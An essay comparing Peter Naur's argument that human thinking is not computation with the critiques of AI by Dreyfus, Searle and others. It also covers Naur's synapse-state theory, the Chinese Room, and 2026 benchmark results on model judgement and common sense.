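# Peter Naur compared with Dreyfus, Searle and other critics of AI

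## Naur's case against thinking machines

Peter Naur (1928–2016) was a Danish computer scientist who came to believe that human thinking has nothing in common with computing. He trained as an astronomer, and at Cambridge in the early 1950s he found that a computer could calculate planetary motion in seconds rather than hours. According to *Peter Naur*, an obituary in Communications of the ACM, he then changed fields and became the main author of the report that defined Algol 60, an influential early programming language. In 1969 the University of Copenhagen made him Denmark's first professor of computer science. DIKU's *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*, a profile by the department he helped to found, credits him with the subject's Danish name, datalogy. He received the 2005 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on programming languages, compilers and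 programming. *Computing Versus Human Thinking* (Naur, 2007), the printed version of his award lecture, covers that work briefly and is mostly about psychology.

Readers compare Naur with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Naur cites none of the three in the award lecture or in the two 1985 papers where his case begins, so anyone comparing them has to work from the arguments.

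### Rules and programs

Naur's case began with a dispute about software. Many computer scientists of the early 1980s regarded intuition as a source of error, which programmers should replace with formal specifications and proofs. In *Intuition in Software Development* (1985), Naur answered that nothing could replace intuition, by which he meant the ordinary, immediate grasp that lets people recognise a face or pick up a cup. Proofs also depend on it. Someone who proves that a basket holds four apples, because it was empty and two girls each put in two, has to see the apples and know that counting works for apples but not for drops of water, which run together in a cup.

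Naur's central argument concerns reading. Suppose a person uses a rule to decide that the marks she sees are a text. She must then decide that this rule is the relevant one. If that decision also takes a rule, she needs another rule to choose that one, and so on without end. People do manage to read, so they cannot depend on rules to decide that they are looking at a text. Naur also described a newspaper advertisement for a film whose title any Dane would presumably read at once as "A Russian in New York", although one of its letters is not in the Danish alphabet. He thought that an analysis by rules would have trouble with that letter.

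The regress does show that a reader cannot consult a separate rule at every step and must at some point just act. But a computer does not consult a rule at every step either. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described the "control", the part of a computer that carries out its instructions, and wrote that engineers build it so that obedience to the instructions "necessarily happens". The circuits pass into the next state without a further instruction telling the machine to follow the next one. So the regress counts against the view that people consult a rule for everything they do, but it leaves open whether the mechanism beneath human intuition could run on a computer.

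In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) made a related claim about what programmers know. He took the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom he later rejected along with most other philosophers. A person who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur held that the main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads of how the program relates to the world. He considered the program text secondary.

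Naur's best evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

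By itself, this anecdote shows only that one set of documents was not enough. Naur argued that no documents could be enough. To change a program well, a programmer must see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People recognise such resemblances as they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of a wine, and nobody can write down the criteria. He concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

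The argument applies to criteria that a person could state. It is weaker against a neural network, a program of connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. Such a network can learn to tell faces apart even though nobody has written down how. In 1985 Naur was criticizing how programmers were managed, and he mentioned the mind only in passing, remarking that treating programmers as replaceable parts fits well with the belief that the mind works like a computer.

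### The critique of Turing

A year later Naur turned to artificial intelligence directly in *Thinking and Turing's test* (1986), where he attacked the proposal now known as the Turing test. Turing began from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He put this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

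Naur summed up his objection in the award lecture by saying that Turing mistakenly assumes thinking is something done by somebody or something, when the first fact of psychology is that thinking goes on. Naur took this first fact from the American psychologist William James, whose *Principles of Psychology* (1890) he ranked with Newton's *Principia*. James did write this, and he wished that English allowed "it thinks", as it allows "it rains", because that would state the fact with the fewest assumptions.

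But the grammar does not settle Turing's question. If thinking goes on as rain does, one can still ask whether it goes on in a given machine, just as one can ask whether it is raining in Copenhagen. James is also hard for Naur to rely on here, because within two pages of the remark about rain in *The Principles of Psychology*, he insists that every thought belongs to someone and that the universal fact of consciousness is "I think". In *William James on the Self and Personality*, Leary lists this personal character as the first feature that James found in thought. Naur might have replied that owning a thought differs from performing it, since a headache is mine but is not something I do. That distinction is fair, but it gives no reason why a machine could not own a thought.

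Turing's proposal hardly depends on a notion of thinking, since he offered the imitation game to avoid defining the word. He was not entirely consistent, because he also called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". He saw that a machine might do something worth calling thinking but very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and set it aside only because it would not apply to a machine that played the game well.

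Naur mostly changed the subject from Turing's question, what a machine could do in conversation, to what happens in a person. In a short review of *Thinking and Turing's test* for a mathematical database, the reviewer reached much the same verdict, finding the analysis of the test's flaws pertinent but the paper at odds with Turing's aim and its alternative unconvincing. Naur's one sound point is that success in the game is no direct evidence of anything like the flow of experience James described.

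### The synapse-state theory

Naur drew on James to explain how thought flows. His lecture starts with habit, which James traced to plasticity, the capacity of connections in the nervous system to be lastingly changed by use. It then describes the stream of thought. At any moment a person has a "thought object" with a few clear cores, which Naur called acquaintance objects, and a vague fringe of other things. Naur said his mother was one such acquaintance object all his life, although each thought of her was different. Attention jumps from core to core within about a second, while recent thoughts linger for 20 seconds or more, a persistence that James called the specious present.

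James did not say where in the nervous system the plasticity lay. Naur found his answer in November 2003, in a 1906 book by the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had named the junctions between nerve cells synapses. In a letter quoted by DIKU, Naur called the day he found it the climax of his career.

The resulting theory has three kinds of parts, which Naur sorted into five layers. Nodes add up the excitation that reaches them, neurons run between the nodes, and synapses pass excitation along with varying ease.

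| Layer | What its synapses join | How the synapses behave |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Every pair of item nodes | Become conductive when both nodes are active together; fade over years without use |
| Attention | Each item node and a common source of excitation | Open for about a second when the node passes a threshold, then need perhaps 20 or 30 seconds to recover |
| Specious present | Each item node and a second common source | Keep a recently active node going, fading over about 20 seconds |
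| Sense | Nodes fed by the senses and every item node | Strengthen with joint activity; a weak flow in reverse gives faint mental images |
| Motor | Every item node and the nodes that drive muscles and glands | Strengthen with training; fade over weeks or months |

The item layer holds what a person knows. Each thing known has a single node, and there are roughly 100,000 nodes. Every node connects to every other, which makes about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 100,000 / 2). Naur put the number of synapses on the order of 10 billion. In a newborn child, these synapses hardly conduct. Whenever two nodes are active at the same time, the synapse between them conducts a little better, and from then on activity in either node tends to arouse the other.

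Naur's worked example is a person who hears the question "When was Mozart's birthday?"

1. The sound of "Mozart" activates a set of nodes in the sense layer. The person has heard the name before, so the synapses from those nodes to the item node MOZART conduct well. Their contributions add up, and MOZART becomes strongly active. This is what Naur means by perception.
2. MOZART passes its threshold. Its attention synapse opens briefly, and its specious-present synapse keeps the node active after the sound has gone.
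3. The sound of "birthday" does the same for the node BIRTHDAY.
4. Both nodes pass excitation to whatever the person associates with them. From MOZART it reaches Salieri, Salzburg, Jupiter, Symphony, Admiration and 1756. From BIRTHDAY it reaches Birth, Date and 1756. Most of these nodes become only weakly active and form the fringe of the thought.
5. The node 1756 receives excitation from both sides. The sum is enough to open its attention synapse, and the year comes to mind.
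6. A synapse from 1756 leads to the spoken words "seventeen fifty-six", and so to the muscles of speech. Meanwhile Admiration sets off a muscle, and sense cells that register the muscle's activity give the person a feeling of admiration.

Naur stressed that this involves no "language processing" and no "memory" container. The labels on the nodes are only for the reader's convenience. The nodes differ only in the state of their synapses.

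This is a clear and quite attractive picture of how one idea calls up another, but a thin account of how a person understands a question. The person in the example asks about a birthday and gets only a year. If the question were about the birthday of Mozart's father, MOZART and BIRTHDAY would both be active again and would bring up 1756 as before, whereas a person who knows the answer says 1719. Some other part of the system would have to register whose birthday the speaker meant. The lecture does not describe such a part, though Naur did say that a full account was "a longer story".

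Naur's physiology is also a mixture. He took it from what scientists had established by around 1910, but its central idea has lasted well, and neuroscientists still trace learning largely to changes in synapses. The rule that joint activity strengthens a connection is usually named after the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who published it in 1949. The idea is older, and *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* records that Hebb said so himself. Naur knew of Hebb's work, since his *A Synapse-State Theory of Mental Life* opens with a long quotation, recognisably Hebb's, about the "cell-assembly", a diffuse group of cells that act together. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, suggests that the cell-assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution, but Naur replaced it with a single node.

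The single node is the weakest part of the model. In *Science versus Philosophy*, a later lecture in Heidelberg, Naur gave one node to Audrey Hepburn and claimed that a 2005 study had confirmed his view experimentally. In that study, one brain cell responded strongly whenever a person saw a picture of Jennifer Aniston. A listener replied in SciLogs' *Peter Naur and the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* that the researchers had tested so few cells and pictures that they were very unlikely to have found the one cell reserved for the actress, if such a cell existed. A more recent experiment had found less specific cells. Researchers still disagree about how narrowly single cells respond, so Naur's view was not absurd, but the study did not establish it.

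Other features of Naur's model fit badly with what is now known about the brain. Naur links every node to every other, but each of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is linked to only a tiny fraction of the rest. His item synapses conduct in both directions, while most real synapses pass signals one way. The lecture also describes no inhibition, the damping of one cell by another. Without inhibition, activity in such a densely connected network would tend to spread to every node at once.

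### "No plastic elements"

Naur ends the lecture with the claim people remember it for, that human thinking is basically a matter of plasticity in the nervous system, while "computers—Turing machines—have no plastic elements". A Turing machine is Turing's abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules.

Taken literally, this is hard to defend. A computer's memory consists of elements whose states change and stay changed, and a program can store a number, raise it every time two events coincide, and lower it otherwise. Programmers train neural networks in much this way, by adjusting the numbers that stand for connection strengths. In 1948 Turing, after whom the award was named, had already described networks of simple neuron-like elements, connected largely at random, that a trainer could educate. He also proposed to simulate both the network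 and its training with a computer program, as Copeland and Proudfoot show in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*.

Naur's own theory looks like an easy thing to simulate. He gave no equations in the lecture, but his description goes over readily into arithmetic. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the activity of node i and w<sub>ij</sub> the conductivity of the synapse between nodes i and j. Then at each moment:

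- x<sub>i</sub> is the sum of w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub> over all the other nodes, plus whatever arrives from the senses, from attention and from the specious present;
- w<sub>ij</sub> rises if x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are both high, and otherwise decays slowly.

Ten billion conductivities, at one byte each, take up ten gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Within weeks of the lecture's publication, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire wrote in *Turing award recipient tears apart artificial intelligence* that he was unsure, more generally, why a Turing machine could not model the nervous system. He thought the better worry was that machine intelligence might be out of reach in practice, if the work of simulating a brain grew too fast with the number of neurons or if rounding errors built up. That would be a serious argument, but Naur did not make it.

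Naur could reply in two ways. First, he could say that conductivity varies continuously, while digital computers move in steps. Turing's proof that one computer can mimic another covers only machines that move in steps, so a digital copy of a continuous system is an approximation. But the theory doesn't seem to need fine precision, since its quantities are "about one second" and "perhaps 20 or 30 seconds". Second, he could say that a number representing a synapse is not plastic, just as a number representing rain is not wet. Searle argued along these lines against the suggestion that a simulated brain would understand. This position is respectable, but Naur would need to explain why thinking depends on the material and not on the pattern of changes, which he doesn't do in the lecture.

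### Description and impossibility

Naur believed that science consists of description, a view he had taken from Bertrand Russell as a young astronomer. He called computing "a form of description" that suits many phenomena but not human thinking. This is a claim about which vocabulary psychologists should use, and it is easier to defend than the claim that no computer could ever think, which is about what machines can be or do.

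People easily confuse the claim that human thinking works differently from a computer with the claim that artificial intelligence is impossible. A listener who heard the lecture in Copenhagen reported in *Peter Naur's Turing Award speech* (2007) that Naur's model works entirely differently from a computer, "thus probably making AIs impossible". A Texan reader, in a letter printed in Communications of the ACM under the heading *Stop Chasing the AI Illusion*, hoped that the article would prove a "nail in the coffin" of artificial intelligence. According to DIKU, Naur's own answer to whether artificial intelligence is possible was "No", so he probably believed both claims, but in the lecture he argued for the first.

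Naur's claim that human thinking is not computation does not establish that machines cannot think. Planetary motion, the subject that first brought him to computers, illustrates why. A planet does not run a program to calculate its orbit, but a computer can calculate that orbit. Someone might object that the computer does not travel round the sun by doing so, and that it could likewise work out a train of thought without thinking. But a machine that simulates addition correctly has added. To conclude that machines cannot think, Naur would have had to show that thinking resembles orbiting more than adding. He would also have had to show that nothing could think except in the human way, which Turing had declined to assume in 1950.

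## Dreyfus and later critics: can skill be reduced to rules?

Naur's lecture left open why a machine that works differently from a person should fail at what the person does. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) addressed this question by arguing that people get through ordinary life by skill, that this skill depends on having a body and caring how things turn out, and that nobody can write it down as rules.

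Dreyfus came to the subject through his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, according to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001). The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then hired him to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, leading figures in symbolic AI. This approach builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, and it dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. Dreyfus wrote a pessimistic report in 1964 and a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

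### Four assumptions

In the book, Dreyfus traced the field's confidence to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain works in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** people can express everything they understand in formal rules that hold whatever the context.
- **Ontological:** the world, so far as people can know it, consists of definite elements that are independent of one another.

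The epistemological assumption matters most, because symbolic AI could survive without the first two. Dreyfus took an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve that keeps the bicycle upright, and a physicist can write a formula for that curve. The cyclist doesn't use the formula, so the psychological assumption is false of cycling, but an engineer might still build a machine that rides by it. Dreyfus therefore saw that he had to go further than Naur did in his lecture, and argue more than that people think in some other way.

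Dreyfus also attacked the ontological assumption. Rules that hold in every context need facts that hold in every context, and he denied that everyday life contains such facts. He relied on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the "simple parts of a chair". Someone repairing a chair will divide it up differently from someone painting it, because their purposes differ. A programmer who looks for elements that are independent of any purpose therefore removes what made them useful.

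This shows that a list of facts is not enough, but a programmer could try to write down the purposes and contexts as well. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, reviewed such attempts. Researchers at MIT began with "microworlds", such as a simulated set of blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved in response to typed commands. They hoped to enlarge the microworlds and join them together. The brothers thought this was hopeless because areas of life such as business and the theatre are not self-contained and make sense only in light of concerns that everyone shares.

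In 1973 Marvin Minsky, who helped lead the MIT work, proposed "frames", data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. Each frame has slots that the programmer fills in advance with what one would normally expect. But something has to decide which frame fits the situation. Winograd himself came to stress how hard it was to formalize the common sense behind that decision. The programmers had run into the same regress of rules that Naur described in his discussion of reading.

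By 1988 the Dreyfus brothers could point to more than a decade without progress on common sense. This was good evidence against symbolic AI, though it didn't prove the approach could never work. They mostly wrote as if they knew this, saying that everyday physics "just may" have no theory to find.

### Skill without rules

Dreyfus argued that skill depends on the body, the situation and human needs rather than on rules. He took much of this from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who practised phenomenology, the description of experience from the first-person point of view. In Heidegger's best-known example, a person hammering exercises a skill among tools, purposes and social roles without needing to represent any of these in her mind. She is already doing something that matters to her, so she does not first list the facts about the workshop and then work out which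 are relevant.

Common sense might be the same kind of skill. A child plays with liquids and solids every day for several years and learns how they typically behave. The brothers suggested that this gives the child know-how rather than a simple theory of physics. Know-how is practical skill that a person cannot fully state as facts or rules.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages of acquiring a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver picks a goal and pays attention to what is relevant to it. A proficient driver coming to a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without deliberating. On this account, rules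 help people start learning, but experts no longer use them.

The brothers also tried a small experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan added up numbers, which he heard at about one a second, while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. This is decent evidence, though from only one player, that a strong player can do without deliberate calculation, at least in fast games. We can learn little from it about whether a computer could also do what Kaplan's brain was doing.

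Chess also shows that a machine can perform a skill well without doing it the way humans do. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The Dreyfus brothers may still have been right about how human masters play.

### Naur's break with philosophy

Naur and Dreyfus both argued from the regress of rules, and both thought that reasoning rests on intuition. Naur's 1985 paper on intuition gives an example that Dreyfus could have used unchanged, a household that shops from a list of minimum and maximum stocks. Someone has to recognise the goods, judge their quality, and see when the plan no longer fits, for instance after a theft or a fire.

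Naur and Dreyfus also both trusted careful description of experience, and their sources were closer than Naur might have liked. James's "fringe" resembles the "horizon" of expectations that Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology and Heidegger's teacher, described around an object, and Husserl had read James. Dreyfus disagreed with Husserl's view that one could spell out the horizon in rules.

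But Naur rejected all of these philosophers except James. After finishing a book on human knowing in 1995, he decided that philosophy was partly to blame for what he saw as the decay of psychology. His next book, *Antiphilosophical Dictionary* (published in Danish in 1999 and in English in 2001), dismisses Descartes, Russell, Heidegger, Wittgenstein and Ryle, whose notion of a theory Naur had used in 1985. The back cover announces a revolt of science and scholarship against philosophy. One Danish reviewer thought the book could be read as "one long fan letter" to James.

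Naur complained in his award lecture that what philosophers say about mental life is "void of empirical support". He cited a study he had done with his colleague Erik Frøkjær, based on statements by 80 professors at Copenhagen University, and took it to confirm that philosophy only confuses science. But even if philosophy did confuse the professors, that would not show that Heidegger's account of using a hammer was wrong. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with Naur's admiration for James, who was a professor of philosophy and relied heavily on introspection.

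Naur also kept some of what he had taken from Ryle. The dictionary's approved terms include "disposition", "knowhow" and "theory". Programmers still read Ryle because of Naur. In CodeUtopia's *Reading The Concept of Mind from a Software Engineering perspective* (2026), a software blogger explains that Naur's paper led to Ryle's book, and that the book then helped explain the paper.

Naur and Dreyfus differ more importantly over the role of the body and other people. In Naur's model, the body mainly supplies sensations and feelings, and other people are mostly things to have associations with. Dreyfus held that one cannot understand intelligence without looking at a whole organism in a whole culture, because these give intelligence its purposes. This at least addresses why one association matters now and another doesn't, which Naur's model does not address. However, Dreyfus didn't supply a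 mechanism, while Naur tried to.

### Neural networks as a rival

Naur's claim about plasticity applied to computers in general, while Dreyfus aimed mostly at symbolic AI. In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother welcomed neural networks as a serious alternative to the symbolic approach.

Neural networks had been out of favour for years. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on what single-layer networks, the simplest kind, could compute. Most researchers concluded that neural networks had no future, though the proofs did not cover networks with several layers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus blamed this conclusion partly on a philosophical prejudice that understanding something means having a theory of it.

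A network that learned a skill from examples would count against that prejudice. The brothers discussed one that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Some of its nodes roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no such interpretation. Although one can always invent a name for whatever a node detects, the brothers pointed out that some of those names may no longer fit if the network learns one more example, so the names do not form a theory of families. Naur's model, with its single nodes, is closer to the older picture in this respect.

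The brothers still doubted that networks would get very far, because of how they generalize. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but any set of examples fits many types. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say either that it failed to generalize or that it generalized by a different definition of the type. Designers dealt with this by building in limits on the generalizations a network could make. The brothers argued that the good sense then belonged to the designer and would not carry over to a new context.

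They thought a network might have to share the brain's size, structure and starting connections to generalize as people do. To learn to do so from its own experience, it would also need human-like desires, emotions and a body that can be injured. This claim is much more definite than Naur's, so it is easier to test. Its weak step is inferring that a machine must resemble people to generalize as they do. People may share a sense of what is reasonable because they share bodies and needs, but a machine might acquire that sense in another way.

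### Later critics

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland defended Dreyfus after neural networks had become successful. In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), he acknowledged impressive progress on particular tasks but denied that it had brought general intelligence much closer. He argued that much human knowledge is tacit and that people acquire it by growing up and acting in the world. In his view, computers are not in the world in this way because they have no body, childhood or culture.

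Peter Denning, a computer scientist like Naur and a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, took a related view of large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. In *The Smallness of Large Language Models* (2023), he argued that there is much more to language and to human beings than such models could master.

Fjelland's argument depends on a clear distinction between narrow and general ability. That distinction was easier to make in 2020, when the famous successes were systems built for single tasks, such as playing Go. A single language model can now write software, discuss a poem and plan an experiment. It may lack something that people have, but critics can no longer identify what is missing simply by pointing out that each machine does one thing.

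### Skill and judgement in 2026

Choosing the next experiment is a good test of Dreyfus's view, because experienced researchers do it partly by feel. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test described an experiment in words, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model read the report and decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

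The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. Roughly speaking, it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end is above the experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert judgement needs a human body. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn found some weaknesses in the models. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions. But the human submissions contained none either, so this can't be what separates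 the models from the experts.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a similar result in mathematics. An OpenAI model picked conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of proving. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. So a model can be good at a task and still be poor at judging how far to trust its own results.

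Dreyfus might have expected machines to do worst on what people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones at the front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

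These numbers probably understate how well the models handle easy questions, because the exam includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. That fits Dreyfus's view that perceiving is not a kind of reasoning. However, only 24 of the 544 questions are about everyday physics or cause and effect, the sort of common sense he expected to stop machines. The exam can't show that the models have mastered it, but it gives little support to the idea that common sense is what stops them.

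At the other extreme, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues also cite a formal version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dreyfus could say that mathematics is a domain where formal rules work, but the rules only determine whether a proof is valid, and mathematicians have always needed something like know-how to find one.

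The result is harder to reconcile with Naur's view that proofs depend on intuition. He was talking about people, and people still have to see that the formal statement in Lean means what they intended. But either something in the machine serves the same function as intuition, or finding a proof doesn't require intuition and Naur was describing only how people do it.

### What the critics got right

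Neural networks support the attack on symbolic AI but weaken the wider doubt about machines. A network follows formal rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of these rules is about mugs, experiments or prime numbers. Engineers got these skills into machines by giving up on writing them down, which is roughly what Dreyfus would have advised. They did it on ordinary digital computers without a human body, which he and his brother thought might well be impossible.

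A defender of Dreyfus can reply that language models still depend on the human body and culture, but indirectly. The Dreyfus brothers considered a network that learned from its own life and a network whose trainer specified the right answers. Language models learn in a third way, from an immense record of human writing and then from people's judgements of their answers. The writers had bodies, needs and a shared world, and the models get their sense of what is relevant second-hand from them. This is probably the best explanation of why the models generalize in ways so similar to people's. But the reply gives up the claim that the learner itself must have a body and needs.

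The critics' best reply is that the purposes came from people. People chose the problems in *TasteVal* and how to score them, and people had wanted for more than 160 years to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. If knowing what is worth doing comes from needing things, machines should be worse at judging it. There is some evidence that they are. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

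However, *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have turned out well. The gap of 17 percentage points is also a difference of degree, which better training might close. Neither experiment shows a difference that training could not close, which is what Dreyfus's argument requires.

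## Searle and Weizenbaum: critics who granted that machines might perform

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) made arguments that do not depend on machines failing at anything. Searle held that a machine could answer questions as well as a person does and still understand nothing. Weizenbaum held that people should not leave certain decisions to computers, even if the computers would get them right. Progress in AI therefore weakens their arguments much less than it weakens Dreyfus's.

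### The Chinese Room

Searle criticized strong AI, his name for the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He did not object to "weak" AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Readers assume that he didn't eat it, though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it contained general information about restaurants.

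Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In Chinese he does everything the computer does, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

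Searle also set the argument out as a "derivation from axioms", to which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives a section of its own. In outline:

1. A program consists only of syntax, that is, of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

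The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the Chinese Room is meant to support the third. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded people as machines. He allowed that a digital computer might think, and denied only that it could do so solely because of its program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a broader conclusion, that human minds are not computer-like information processors. Searle was a little more cautious about this in his 1980 paper, where he accepted as an "empirical possibility" that a program is part of how people understand stories, though he saw no reason to believe it.

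Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program. The man in the room could also do the arithmetic of a neural network, so the argument applies to today's language models too.

### Three replies

Researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

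The man could truthfully say that he doesn't understand Chinese, but something in him might still understand it. Suppose he had memorized a chess program written in symbols he couldn't interpret. He might beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing chess, and his ignorance wouldn't show that nothing in him was selecting good moves. Searle thought that a Chinese "subsystem" in the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but he needed to prove this. He had a stronger point when he complained that his opponents' only evidence for understanding was the quality of the answers, since the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

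The picture of a man with a rule book may also be misleading. If a language model needs a trillion arithmetic steps for each word, a man doing one step a second would take more than 30,000 years per word. Searle could fairly say that speed makes no difference in principle, but people's confidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese probably comes from imagining something much simpler.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot that could see through a camera, walk about and hammer nails. Searle pointed out that they were already conceding that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This shows that the man wouldn't learn what the symbols mean, but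 not that the robot wouldn't, so Searle's answer works only if he has already dealt with the systems reply.

The reply to Searle that matters most for a comparison with Naur came from Berkeley and MIT. It held that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the computer with a man who turns valves on a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down. Searle could therefore agree with Lemire that a Turing machine might model the nervous system, and still deny that the model would understand anything.

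### Syntax in people and in programs

Naur could not simply have borrowed Searle's argument, because in his 1985 paper on intuition he denied that human reading divides into syntax and semantics. He accepted that the division is useful in designing compilers, but thought that people who describe a language choose such terms for convenience. He also cited a study of a text editor whose users "made no distinction between syntax and semantics". They equated the editor with its commands, and many were surprised to learn afterwards that the two versions they had tried could do exactly the same things.

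These claims are compatible, because Searle's first premise is about programs and Naur's denial is about people. Searle never said that people work out the syntax of a sentence and then add the meaning. He saw no reason to think that his understanding of English involved a formal program. Naur could therefore have restated the argument in his own terms: a program works only with the forms of symbols, while a person takes in a text as a whole, which no amount of work with forms can achieve.

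The two views are still hard to hold together. If "syntax" is only a convenient term of description, then saying that a computer has nothing but syntax is also only a convenient way of describing it, and it is unclear why that description should limit what the machine can do.

### What the brain contributes

Searle and Naur both tied thought to biology. Searle held that the brain's "causal powers" produce understanding, much as a plant's chemistry produces sugar. He thought other materials might have the same powers, and that only research could settle which ones do. But he didn't say what the powers are, so nobody can test for them. Suppose a surgeon replaced a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that passed on the same signals. The patient would keep talking as before, and Searle's account gives no way to tell whether she still understood what she was saying.

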